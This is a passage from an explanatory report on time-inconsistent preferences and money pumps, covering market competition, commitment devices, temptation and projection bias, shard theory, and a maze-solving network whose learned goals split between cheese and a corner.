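So far the agent has dealt with a single trader. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that competition between traders can prevent money pumps. The consumers in their model can have any time-separable preferences, which roughly means that the value of consumption on one day doesn't depend on consumption on other days, and can be entirely wrong about what they will do later. In competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with.

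*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives the example of a naive consumer who starts with 3 units of consumption for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Utility is logarithmic, and the consumer gives each future day half the weight of the present day. A monopolist first offers to exchange these amounts for 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46, which the consumer finds just as good. The next day, the monopolist offers 1.84 and 0.92 for the two remaining amounts of 1.46, and the consumer is again just willing to accept.

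| | Today | Tomorrow | Day after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| After both trades with a monopolist | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
| After both trades in a competitive market | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The consumer ends up with less on every day. In the competitive market, the first trade gives them 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and the second takes them back to 3, 2 and 1. They still change their mind, but competing traders can't charge them for it. A sophisticated consumer would not lose anything to the monopolist either, because the monopolist's best offer would leave the original amounts unchanged.

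Competition has the same effect on the round trip for the two checks. If changing a booking costs traders nothing, rivals will undercut each other until the fee is close to zero. If each change costs them 1, they must charge at least that much, and the naive agent still loses 2, although the traders make no profit. This fits Yariv and Laibson's finding in *Safety in Markets* (2004) that when trading has costs, money pumps are plausible only if people are wrong about their own future behaviour.

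Selden and Wei show that consumers whose preferences are not time-separable can also be safe from money pumps. In a market, nobody can money-pump a consumer whose naive and sophisticated plans are the same and match some set of unchanging preferences.

However, competition doesn't guarantee good outcomes. In another of Laibson's examples, the same consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days. Trading in a competitive market leaves them with 3, 2 and 1. Nobody has taken anything from them, since the total is still 6, but every self is worse off. The first self has more today but dislikes the larger drop by the third day, the second self has less to look forward to, and the third self has less to consume. This happens whether the consumer is naive or sophisticated. A sophisticated first self could prevent this by buying a commitment for the later days, but only if no other trader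 can undo the commitment.

Stopping rival traders from interfering can be useful. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, study contracts between firms and naive consumers with present bias. They find that the harm this bias does to consumers disappears as contracts get longer, even if the firms have all the bargaining power. But it does not disappear if firms can't offer exclusive contracts or don't know how biased the consumers are.

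### What it costs to be safe

The simplest defence is to refuse trades that a later self would reverse. This protects the agent from the round trip, but it leaves the agent with the quick check even though its planning self would have paid up to 2.4 for a full one. It also doesn't prevent the protection payment.

The agent can instead bind itself before the trader arrives. If it can lock its booking for 1, it has no reason to pay the trader 3 for protection, so it loses only 1. But it gives up flexibility, and Laibson warns that irreversible contracts are risky if people may have made a mistake.

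Resolve costs the agent no money. If the trader knows that the agent will keep its booking for the full check, the trader cannot credibly threaten to sell it a quick one, and so has no protection to sell. But when the trader offers the quick check for 1, the deadline self has to turn down an outcome worth 5.8 to it and accept one worth 4.4. Rabinowicz thinks that people can strengthen their resolve with practice, but that it tends to be weaker over long periods. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent could be resolute and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments.

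Dealing with several traders lowers the fees, but comparing offers takes time, and the agent has no choice of trader if one controls the bookings. Competing traders can also make it harder for the agent to bind itself, because any of them may help the deadline self escape the commitment.

The agent could also bring its selves' weights closer together. If each self gives the other's values a weight of 0.4, for example, the trader can collect less than 0.96 per round trip instead of almost 4.8. If both selves use the same average of their weights, the trader can't profit at all, because the agent will pay the same price for a full check at both times. But one self may then have to accept the check it likes less.

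## Savers, gym members and borrowers: what people with changing preferences do

How well an agent foresees its later choices affects both whether it binds itself and whether it can be money-pumped. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito (2007) tried to find out which of these three kinds of chooser people are. They gave 50 students at the University of York a set of decision trees in which attitudes to risk, rather than the passage of time, often make later choices conflict with plans.

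In one decision tree, a student can settle immediately for a 25 percent chance of £31 and a 75 percent chance of £1. A student who plays on has a 75 percent chance of getting nothing and a 25 percent chance of reaching a second choice, between £30 for certain and an 80 percent chance of £50. At the start, some people like the plan to play on and then gamble best, which gives them a 20 percent chance of £50 overall. But when they reach the second choice, they may prefer the certain £30.

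A naive student plays on, meaning to gamble, but then takes the £30. This gives the student a 25 percent chance of £30, which is worse than settling at the start. A sophisticated student foresees the change in preference and settles at the start. A resolute student plays on and gambles as planned.

One choice reveals little about a person, because people who answer the same question twice give different answers 25 to 35 percent of the time. Hey and Lotito therefore recorded each student's choices in 12 decision trees and bids for the right to play each one, then worked out which type best fitted all 24 responses.

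| | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 students | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| The 28 whose attitudes to risk clearly allowed a conflict | 15 | 12 | 1 |

The second row is more informative, because the three types behave alike if a person's plans and later choices never conflict. The number of resolute students surprised Hey and Lotito, who suggest that students had time to work out a strategy because they spent 15 minutes practising and bidding on each group of four trees. The resolute students kept to their plans, but we can't tell from the data whether they acted against their preferences at the time or had come to value keeping the plan.

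The proportions also vary with the task. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, asked people to decide twice how to divide a sum of money, with a random event between the decisions. Most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated and few were naive.

In *Anticipating preference reversals*, Le Yaouanq (2015) measured foresight more directly, using forgetfulness instead of changing preferences. Participants could win a prize on each of ten days if they remembered to log in to a website. Beforehand, they revealed what fixed chance of the prize they considered as good as relying on their memory. Someone who asked for an 80 percent chance but logged in on only six days had been too optimistic. Overall, 56 percent of participants were too optimistic, 29 percent predicted correctly and 15 percent were too pessimistic. Most of the optimists knew that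 they would sometimes forget but underestimated how often.

### A savings account with a lock

If people foresee that they will spend money they mean to save, some should want to put it out of reach. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested this with a rural bank in the Philippines in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). They surveyed 1,777 current or former clients and offered 710 of them an account that blocked withdrawals until a date the client chose or until the balance reached an amount the client chose. It paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was the only reason to prefer it. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28 percent) opened one.

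After a year, the average balance of clients in the group chosen for the offer had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than that of a control group, a difference equal to roughly 80 percent of their starting balance. This average includes people who turned the account down. The evidence that the lock itself caused the increase is weaker. Another group received the same home visit and the same encouragement to save and set goals, but was not offered the account. Balances in the group chosen for the offer rose by an average of 288 pesos more than in this group, a difference that could be due to chance. A few large savers can distort an average, but they have little effect on the share of clients whose savings increased at all, which was about 6 percentage points higher in the group chosen for the offer than in the group that only got the visit.

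Half of the accounts never received a second deposit. But clients renewed 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year, so those clients at least did not seem to regret the restriction.

Ashraf and colleagues also asked everyone in the survey to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. About 27.5 percent were less patient in the near choice, as present bias predicts, and 19.8 percent were less patient in the distant one. People answered both questions in one interview, and Halevy found that reversals measured on a single day are an unreliable sign of inconsistency. If mistakes are equally common in both directions, they could explain most of the 27.5 percent as well as the 19.8 percent.

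If these reversals were only mistakes, though, they would not predict who opens an account. Women with the first kind of reversal were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open one, while the opposite reversal did not predict opening one. For men, the effect was small and could be due to chance. One possible reason for the difference is that women in the region usually manage the household's money, so they may be more aware of the problem.

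Some clients may have wanted to keep money from relatives rather than from their later selves. Ashraf and colleagues found that married women were no more likely than single women to open an account, which counts against the idea that wives were hiding money from their husbands. But most single women there live with extended family, who may also make demands on their savings.

### Penalties that are too small

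A lock on withdrawals does nothing to make people deposit more. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested a stricter account on a sample of 913 low-income people, also in the Philippines. Clients agreed to make a fixed deposit every week or two and chose their own penalty, which the bank would give to charity if they fell three deposits behind. Of the 423 people offered this account, 114 accepted.

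By the date each person had set for their goal, people offered the account had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, compared with 148 pesos more for people offered an account that only restricted withdrawals. But while 51 clients completed their plan, the other 63 (55 percent) defaulted and lost their penalty, usually about a day's wage.

The defaulters might have been unlucky, since even a sensible saver can fall ill or lose a job. John's main evidence against this is the timing. If misfortune were equally likely each week, the remaining savers would keep defaulting at a steady rate. But 35 of the 63 defaulters never made a deposit after the opening one, and only 10 defaulted after more than five further deposits. Bad luck could still produce some of this pattern if a few people have much less stable incomes than others, because those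 people would tend to default first.

John's preferred explanation is that many clients knew they would be tempted but underestimated how strongly, so they chose penalties too small to change their behavior. An agent that only partly foresees the weights it will have at the deadline can make the same mistake. The survey data fit this explanation. Among people with similar present bias, those who were more aware of temptation were less likely to accept the account. Those who did accept it chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

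John also compared commitment devices from other studies. Many people fail to follow through on the commitments they choose.

| Commitment | Share of people offered it who accepted | Share of those who followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Account that restricts withdrawals (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | 50% made another deposit |
| Account with fixed deposits (John) | 27% | 45% completed the plan |
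| Savings lost after a failed nicotine test | 11% | 34% passed |
| Prepaid doctor's visits for high blood pressure | about 14% | 34% made at least one visit |
| Pledge never to go 14 days without visiting a gym | 12% | 63% kept it |

A commitment may still benefit someone who fails to keep it. Someone who smokes less for five months and then fails the test loses money but may be healthier. But high take-up is not good evidence that binding commitments help the people who choose them.

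### Contracts to exercise less

High take-up of commitment contracts may not show that people want to bind themselves. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym a set number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment can never leave someone with more money, so the only sensible reason to choose it is to influence one's own later behaviour. Even so, 64 percent chose it when the condition was at least 8 visits, 49 percent when it was 12 and 32 percent when it was 16.

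The researchers then offered the reverse contract, which paid $80 only to people who stayed below the same number of visits. Few gym members are likely to need help exercising less, yet between 27 and 34 percent chose it. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Some people may want to commit to going more or to going less, but it is hard to see why so many would want both. Carrera and colleagues think that many participants misjudged what the contracts were worth, and their checks suggest that people had not simply confused the two contracts.

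Another result supports this. Some participants received information about their past gym attendance and a warning that members tended to overestimate their future visits. This made them more aware of their inconsistency but less likely to accept a contract to go more often. They probably realised they might miss the target and lose the $80.

Contracts are also a crude measure because people can only accept or refuse them, so Carrera and colleagues devised a finer test. Suppose someone expects to go to the gym 8 times and already earns a small reward per visit. Another dollar per visit should be worth about $8 to them. If they would give up $10 for it, the extra $2 shows that they value the reward's effect on their own behaviour. On average, participants valued each extra visit caused by a reward at $1.78 to $3.00. This suggests that people want to influence their later behaviour, but those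 who wanted it most were no more likely to accept the contracts.

People randomly assigned the 12-visit condition went to the gym 3.5 more times in the four weeks. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who chose a contract were worse off on average, by $7.91 for 8 visits, $18.69 for 12 and $10.51 for 16. Some missed the target and lost the $80. Others put off going and then crowded their visits into the last weeks. A reward for each visit would have raised attendance as much with less waste.

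### Why sophisticated people may not bind themselves

Outside experiments, few people buy commitment devices. Laibson (2018) lists some examples, such as web blockers, alarm clocks that run away and promises to pay colleagues $1,000 for missing a deadline. In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, Laibson (2015) argues that sophisticated people often shouldn't use such devices, even though theory seems to imply that they should. In his account, what they give up by committing tends to outweigh the benefit they expect, which makes demand for commitment a special case.

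An example from Laibson's lecture slides shows how small the benefit of commitment can be. A person chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into a task. The effort brings an immediate loss of *e*²/2 and a later benefit of *e*. Judged in advance, an effort of 1 is best and is worth 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. When the time comes, present bias multiplies the later benefit by β, so the person chooses an effort of β. If β is 0.7, that effort is worth 0.7 − 0.245 = 0.455 by the earlier standard. Committing to an effort of 1 therefore gains 0.045, or 9 percent of the task's maximum value.

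In general, the gain is (1 − β)²/2, so a bias half as large makes commitment worth only a quarter as much, because effort slightly below the best level does almost no harm. Losing flexibility, however, can do a lot of harm. Suppose the person might learn on the day that the effort will bring no benefit. If β is 0.7 and the chance of this is more than about 8 percent, staying free is better than committing to an effort of 1. A small fee or some paperwork could also cancel the gain.

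People who are only partly aware of their bias see even less reason to commit. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the gym members they studied had an average β of 0.55 but believed it was 0.84. In Laibson's example, a person with these values would gain 20 percent of the task's value by committing but would expect to gain less than 3 percent.

The argument depends on effort being adjustable, so that a small bias causes only a small shortfall. The agent choosing between a full and a quick check has no middle option, so it loses 2.4 as soon as its preference reverses. Commitment is also more attractive when people don't have to commit everything they have. In *Self Control and Commitment*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues let participants divide money between an ordinary account and one that restricted withdrawals. When both paid the same interest, the strictest version of the restricted account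 attracted the most money. Participants could commit some of their money and keep the rest in the ordinary account for unexpected expenses.

People may also accept restrictions they did not look for. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) suggests that people choose organisations whose members have done well, even if they don't understand why. If those members did well because the organisation limited their choices, naive newcomers will have their choices limited too.

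### Choosing a snack while hungry

Hunger changes preferences differently from the passage of time, because it comes and goes. In 1998, Read and van Leeuwen asked 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery a week later. The snack would arrive either just after lunch, when people are usually full, or late in the afternoon, when they are usually hungry. The researchers also varied when they asked, so some people chose while hungry and others while full. The table shows the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

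| | Snack due when full | Snack due when hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while full | 26% | 56% |
| Chose while hungry | 42% | 78% |

People expected to want something more filling in the late afternoon and chose accordingly, so the difference between the columns need not involve inconsistency.

The difference between the rows is harder to defend, because hunger today barely predicts hunger at a set time next week. Yet being hungry today raised the share choosing an unhealthy snack by 16 to 22 percentage points. This is projection bias, the tendency to assume that present tastes will last. If the people whose hunger was the same at both times chose correctly, the others adjusted in the right direction, but by roughly 30 to 40 percent too little. This measure is rough because it compares shares of people, not the strength of their preferences.

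Strack and Taubinsky's explanation for the switches to unhealthy snacks on the day is that people had learned how hungry they were. It doesn't account for the effect of hunger a week earlier.

Projection bias also appears in shopping. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied catalogue orders for cold-weather clothing and found that buyers were more likely to return items they had ordered on colder days. A drop of 30 degrees Fahrenheit in the order-day temperature raised the chance of a return by about 4 percent. Impulse buying alone wouldn't explain the effect of temperature.

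Like many of the savers in the Philippines, someone with projection bias may foresee a conflict but choose a penalty too small to prevent it.

### Gym memberships

A company can profit from such mistakes without leading a customer through a cycle of trades. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who paid a monthly fee of more than $70 went an average of 4.3 times a month, so each visit cost them over $17. They could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. According to John, fewer than one in five people on monthly contracts went often enough to make the membership worthwhile, and the average loss was about $600 per membership.

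The simplest explanation is that people sign up expecting to go more often than they do, so they pay for visits they don't make. The gym members in the study by Carrera and colleagues also overestimated how often they would go. But a sophisticated person might choose a flat fee deliberately, since their later self is more likely to go if each visit is free. Others may just dislike paying every time.

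The length of gym memberships makes these alternatives less convincing as a full explanation. Monthly contracts renewed automatically until the member cancelled, while annual contracts ended unless the member renewed. People on monthly contracts paid extra for the freedom to leave early, yet they were 17 percent more likely to stay for over a year. A wish to bind themselves doesn't explain this, but naivety does if members kept putting off cancelling.

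### Loans that are cheap if repaid on time

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) modeled how lenders can exploit the same kind of error. In their model, a loan has attractive terms for borrowers who repay on time and a large penalty for those who put off repayment. Naive borrowers expect to repay on time and then don't. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that many credit cards and subprime mortgages had terms like these.

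Suppose someone with a β of 1/2 arranges a loan in January for a purchase in February that is worth 120 to them. They can repay 100 in March or 180 in April. In January, both repayments lie in the future, so they plan to pay the 100 and gain 20. In March, paying 180 in April feels like paying 90, which is less than paying 100 now, so they wait. Judged by their January preferences, the loan leaves them 60 worse off. A sophisticated borrower would foresee the delay and refuse the loan.

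Being slightly naive can be almost as costly as being completely naive. Suppose the borrower believes that their β will be 0.51 when it will actually be 0.5, and the lender sets the April repayment at 198. The borrower expects the delayed payment to feel like 0.51 × 198, or about 101, so they still plan to pay the 100 in March. When March comes, the delayed payment feels like 99, so they put off paying. Similarly, in John's theory of penalties, a penalty that is only slightly too small fails completely.

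This resembles the round trip between the two checks. In both cases, the earlier self accepts a deal because of a plan, and the later self pays to abandon the plan. The lender can put both offers into one contract, whereas the trader has to return with a second offer under the deadline. But the borrower gets the use of the money and the gym member gets some exercise, so neither is left with the same holdings and less money. Delayed repayment is also not dominated by repaying on time, since the March self prefers it.

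Competition doesn't protect these borrowers, though it can protect people from a money pump. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, lenders compete and make no profit, but naive borrowers still suffer large losses. Lenders expect to collect penalties, so they compete by offering more generous basic terms. These terms encourage people to borrow more than they would if they knew how they would repay the loan.

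Heidhues and Kőszegi find that banning large penalties for putting off small repayments can make borrowers better off. If the penalty were limited to 20, the borrower in the example would still wait until April, because paying 120 then would feel like paying only 60. But waiting would add 20 to their repayment instead of 80.

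## The supermarket sweets aisle: shard theory on values that guard against each other

A locked savings account takes an option away from a later self. Someone who wants to eat fewer sweets can also try to avoid craving them by staying out of the supermarket's sweets aisle. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed on the AI Alignment Forum in September 2022, explains this behaviour in a way that could also apply to AI systems.

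*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, describes shards as influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and activate in particular contexts. In its example, a person sees a friend smile and the brain's reward system responds. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts come more readily in similar situations, and the person now values friendship.

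Turner and Pope say that people have many such values, only some of which are active at any moment, and they describe the active ones as bidding for plans. The person predicts where a plan would lead, and each active shard makes the plan more or less likely to be chosen, depending on whether the predicted outcome includes the kind of thing that formed the shard. The bidding is a metaphor, since they think most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. In this report's terms, a shard is a value whose weight depends on the situation.

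### The shopper's route

In Turner and Pope's example, a shopper avoids the sweets aisle. When the shopper plans the trip, no sweets are in view, so the value for sweets is barely active, while other values, such as health, are active. The shopper predicts that walking down the aisle would end in buying sweets, and rejects that route because of the active values. The shopper then goes another way, and nothing triggers the value for sweets.

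Suppose buying sweets scores −3 on health and 5 on sweetness, and the direct route through the aisle saves time worth 1. Health and time always count in full. Sweetness is multiplied by an activation of 0.1 when the shopper plans and 1 in the aisle.

| Outcome | Value when planning | Value in the aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, no sweets | 1 | 1 |
| Long route, no sweets | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route, sweets | −1.5 | 3 |

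A naive shopper takes the direct route intending to buy nothing, but buys sweets. A resolute shopper takes the same route and buys nothing. A sophisticated shopper takes the long way, which is a dominated outcome, as abstaining was for Hammond's potential addict.

The detour prevents the change in weights instead of binding the later self, much as starting a job early avoids the pressure of a deadline. The shopper could turn back for the sweets at any time before paying, but with an activation of 0.1, buying them would be worth −2.5, so the shopper doesn't want to. Backward induction can deal with this if the decision tree records which weights follow each route. The planner then needs to know what sets off the craving as well as what the craving would lead to.

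Shard theory differs from the usual picture of sophisticated choice mainly in that the planner's weights also depend on the situation. Suppose the shopper passes a chocolate poster on the way in, which raises the activation to 0.5. Buying sweets on the direct route is now worth 0.5, more than the long route, so the shopper heads for the aisle despite foreseeing what will happen there. With these numbers, the shopper takes the detour only if the activation is below 0.4 when choosing the route.

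### Would a utility maximiser avoid the aisle?

The shopper's detour can seem like evidence against a fixed utility function, because a utility maximiser would apparently never take the long route. If the shopper's ranking of purchases and journey times never changes, a shelf of sweets can do no harm, because the shopper can walk past it.

The argument assumes that resisting is free. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, drop this assumption. Their example is someone who in the morning wants a vegetarian lunch but knows that at lunchtime they will crave a hamburger. This person likes a menu with only the vegetarian dish best, a menu with both dishes less, and a menu with only the hamburger least. They would resist the hamburger if both were available, but they would rather not have to. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula for the value of a menu is

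max(*u* + *v*) − max(*v*)

where *u* measures how good each option is when the person is committed to it, *v* measures how tempting it is, and each maximum is taken over everything on the menu. The person chooses the option with the highest *u* + *v*. The cost of self-control is the difference in *v* between the most tempting option and the chosen one.

Suppose that buying nothing has a *u* and a *v* of 0 for the shopper, while sweets have a *u* of −3 and a *v* of 2. In the aisle, the shopper buys nothing, because 0 is more than −3 + 2, but resisting the sweets lowers the shopper's utility by 2. Taking the direct route adds back only 1, so that route is worth −1 overall, while the long route is worth 0. The shopper therefore takes the long route to avoid sweets that they would not have bought anyway.

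If *v* is 5 instead, the shopper gives in. The direct route is then worth −2, compared with −4 if the shopper had resisted. The planner agrees with giving in, because once the shopper is in the aisle, buying sweets is better than struggling not to. So the two selves don't disagree, and Gul and Pesendorfer say their model involves no dynamic inconsistency.

A utility maximiser can therefore avoid the aisle, provided its utility depends on what it could have bought as well as on what it did buy. Gul and Pesendorfer's model rules out some behaviour, so it doesn't just relabel outcomes until any behaviour counts as consistent. If someone likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the model requires them to rank the combined menu no higher than A and no lower than B, and people's choices could violate that requirement.

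### Cues and the hot mode

Another explanation is that the shopper would buy the sweets by mistake. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) assume that addicts often use drugs by mistake, that experience sensitises them to cues in their surroundings that trigger drug use, and that they understand this and manage it. In their model, a person in a "cold" mode makes sensible long-run choices, knowing that a cue may switch them into a "hot" mode in which they lose control.

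The shopper's choice then depends on the chance, *p*, that the aisle sets off the hot mode. If sweets count as a loss of 3, the direct route is worth 1 − 3*p* to the cold shopper, who takes the long route if *p* is above a third. Strictly speaking, this isn't dynamic inconsistency either, because the hot shopper is simply making an error.

*A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* is closer to the idea of shifting value weights. In its model, the hot and cold selves have preferences that can conflict, and a cue increases the hot self's weight in the decision. The cue doesn't have to lead to anything bad. In one of the paper's examples, a picture of a starving child triggers a wish to donate. Many people would agree with the hot self's choice in that case.

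### What would tell these accounts apart

The reversal alone does little to show which account is right. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, report that in finite settings their model can reproduce all the behaviour that time-inconsistent models generate. The accounts can be distinguished by what people will give up to avoid temptation, and when they will do so.

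In *Harmful Addiction* (2005), Gul and Pesendorfer explain that people in their model value commitment because it reduces temptation, whereas in models with several selves commitment is useful only if it changes behaviour. So if a shopper who is certain to buy no sweets still takes a detour to avoid the aisle, that is evidence that temptation itself makes the shopper worse off. Shard theory could explain the detour only by adding another value, such as a dislike of cravings.

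The accounts also make different predictions if the supermarket puts the sweets in plain wrappers behind a curtain, where the shopper knows they are and can still take them. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, sweets tempt because they are available, so the curtain makes no difference. In shard theory and the cue models, the trigger is seeing the sweets, so the shopper no longer needs the detour.

A ban would help both shoppers, but a tax can help one and hurt the other. Suppose the shopper has to use the aisle and a tax reduces the value of buying sweets by 2.5. Both the shopper with shifting weights and the one with a *v* of 5 now stop buying. The first shopper's planning self gains, because the outcome improves from −2.5 to 0. The second shopper was better off giving in, at −3, than resisting, at −5. The tax makes giving in worse without making the sweets less tempting, so this shopper now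 resists and is worse off by 2.

Gul and Pesendorfer apply this reasoning to cigarettes. They predict that smokers will vote against higher taxes, while Gruber and Kőszegi's model, which treats a person as several selves, implies that smokers should want a tax of at least $1 a pack. In a February 2002 poll in Connecticut, 66 percent of smokers opposed a 61-cent increase and 32 percent supported it. Among non-smokers, 19 percent opposed it and 78 percent supported it. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that many voters probably cared about the state's budget deficit. Smokers also have an ordinary financial reason to oppose a tax that only they pay, so the poll is weak evidence for either model.

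Gul and Pesendorfer recognise that random temptation would count against their rule about combined menus. Imagine a shopper who is calm half the time and otherwise takes whatever is most tempting. When planning, they value fruit at 4, crackers at 2, an ice lolly at 0 and chocolate at −4, and the lolly tempts them most. A shop with fruit and chocolate is worth 0 on average, and one with crackers and lollies is worth 1. A shop that sells all four is worth 2, because the shopper takes fruit when calm and a lolly when tempted. The rule forbids preferring the combined shop to both of the others, but that preference makes sense for someone whose cravings come and go.

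Choices alone may not be enough to identify a cue's effect. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* fully characterises its model using conditions that combine choices with other kinds of data.

### How new and how precise is shard theory?

Some readers on the forum where Turner and Pope published their theory thought most of its true claims were old. Similar claims had come from researchers on predictive processing, which treats the brain as constantly predicting its inputs, and from people who model the mind as a group of agents. These critics also complained that the new vocabulary made the earlier work harder to find. The idea of bidding has a precedent in neuroscience too. Neuroscientists describe the lamprey, a parasitic fish, as choosing what to do through competing bids from different brain regions, with the strongest bid getting control of the muscles.

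In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compares the theory with research on human learning. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but it omits top-down influences, which may make values less tied to the contexts in which people learned them. For example, someone who becomes convinced that pigs are sentient may stop eating pork at once, in every setting, after years of enjoying it. It is hard to see which past rewards would have made the new concern strong enough to outweigh the enjoyment.

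I find the lack of precision a more serious problem.

 

Turner and Pope gave no formula for combining bids, and different rules lead to different behaviour. When the chocolate poster raises the activation to 0.5, the shopper goes through the aisle if the bids are added up. If the strongest single bid wins, as in the lamprey, health (3 against) beats sweetness (2.5 in favour) and the shopper stays away. Without an independent way to identify a person's shards and measure how active they are, either result could be counted as a success for the theory.

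### What training would do to an AI system

LessWrong's wiki page *Shard Theory* suggests that large neural networks could contain shards sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another. But a very simple value, more like a thermostat, could still produce a detour around the sweets aisle if another part of the system predicts the outcome of each plan, including how the agent will behave when its situation changes. The value for health only has to count against plans predicted to end in eating sweets. Whether the agent is naive or sophisticated then depends on the predictions, not on how complex its values are.

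An agent that makes no predictions could also learn the detour as a habit if training happened to reward it. So an AI system that keeps away from a trigger isn't necessarily planning against its later self.

The values active during planning depend on what training has reinforced, so the sweets example may be fragile. In CHAI's example, the friend's smile reinforces both the joke and the earlier decision to meet the friend. By the same process, the reward from sweets should reinforce the decision to walk towards them. The value for sweets would then become active while the shopper is choosing a route, and the shopper would stop taking the detour. Detours seem most likely when a value is activated by seeing something but not by thinking about it.

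Training might also remove the disagreement. If it scores a whole episode by one fixed standard, an agent whose later choices undo its earlier ones will tend to score lower than one whose choices are consistent. But this pressure exists only in situations that come up in training, and only where the disagreement lowers the score. If two values always lead to the same action in training, the agent is under no pressure to settle which matters more.

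### A network drawn to cheese and to a corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network with this history in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner supervised. Other researchers had trained the 3.5-million-parameter network to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. They always placed the cheese in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, so heading for the corner worked about as well as heading for the cheese.

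Mini and colleagues then looked at 5,239 mazes in which the cheese was elsewhere and the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time. The distances were the number of steps from the separating square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The network was more likely to reach the cheese when each distance was short.

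Walls can make nearby cheese a long walk away, so an agent that just wants cheese soon should count steps and ignore the straight-line distance. If cheese on the other side of a wall still attracts the network, seeing it close by may be activating the goal, as the sight of sweets does for the shopper. The evidence for this is thin. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 percent. Among 13 networks trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes, that distance had the expected effect in nine, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. The other two distances had the expected effect in all 13, but a fixed ranking that discounted cheese and corner by the steps needed to reach them could explain some of that.

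Stronger evidence comes from inside the network. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the separating square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 percent when the cheese in the other maze was in the same place. Altering just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the network towards a chosen spot.

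The researchers could also adjust the two goals separately. Subtracting the activity pattern the cheese produced made the network less likely to go for it, and adding a pattern associated with the corner made it more likely to go there. Doing both at once had both effects, roughly as one would expect if each goal had its own weight. But adding the cheese pattern didn't make the network seek cheese more, and moving the actual cheese steered the network better than any edit to the 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

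None of this tests whether one goal can guard against another. The mazes have no loops, so only one route connects any two squares, and a network heading for the corner could not detour around the cheese. A maze with two routes to the corner, one of them passing the cheese, would allow a direct test.

Later work on language models bears on whether training makes goals more consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, found that models' preferences become more coherent as the models get larger. But a model could answer one kind of question coherently and still have a different ranking in another setting, just as the shopper has one coherent ranking at home and another in the aisle. Nottingham, in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, distinguishes strong preferences, which persist across reasonable changes of context and wording, from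 weak ones, which show up as averages over many trials but flip under different conditions. Weak preferences might come from values that only some contexts activate, or they might be noise. Telling these apart would require testing whether the same context reliably brings back the same ranking.

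## Work or play: fixed weights on values with different discount rates

The shopper's weights change when sweets come into view. But an agent whose situation and weights stay the same can also become dynamically inconsistent if it adds up values that it discounts at different rates.

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) gives an example called the Procrastinator's Peril, in which an agent chooses between work and play every day. Today's play is worth 0.5 and today's work 0.3. The pleasure of play comes mostly at once, so the agent halves the value of play for each day of delay. The benefits of work come later anyway, so the agent values tomorrow's work at 0.9 times today's. It gives work and play a weight of 1 each and adds up the discounted values.

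| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it makes the same calculation with the same weights. Working from then on is worth 3.00, and playing one more day first is worth 3.20, so it plays again. It never starts work and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

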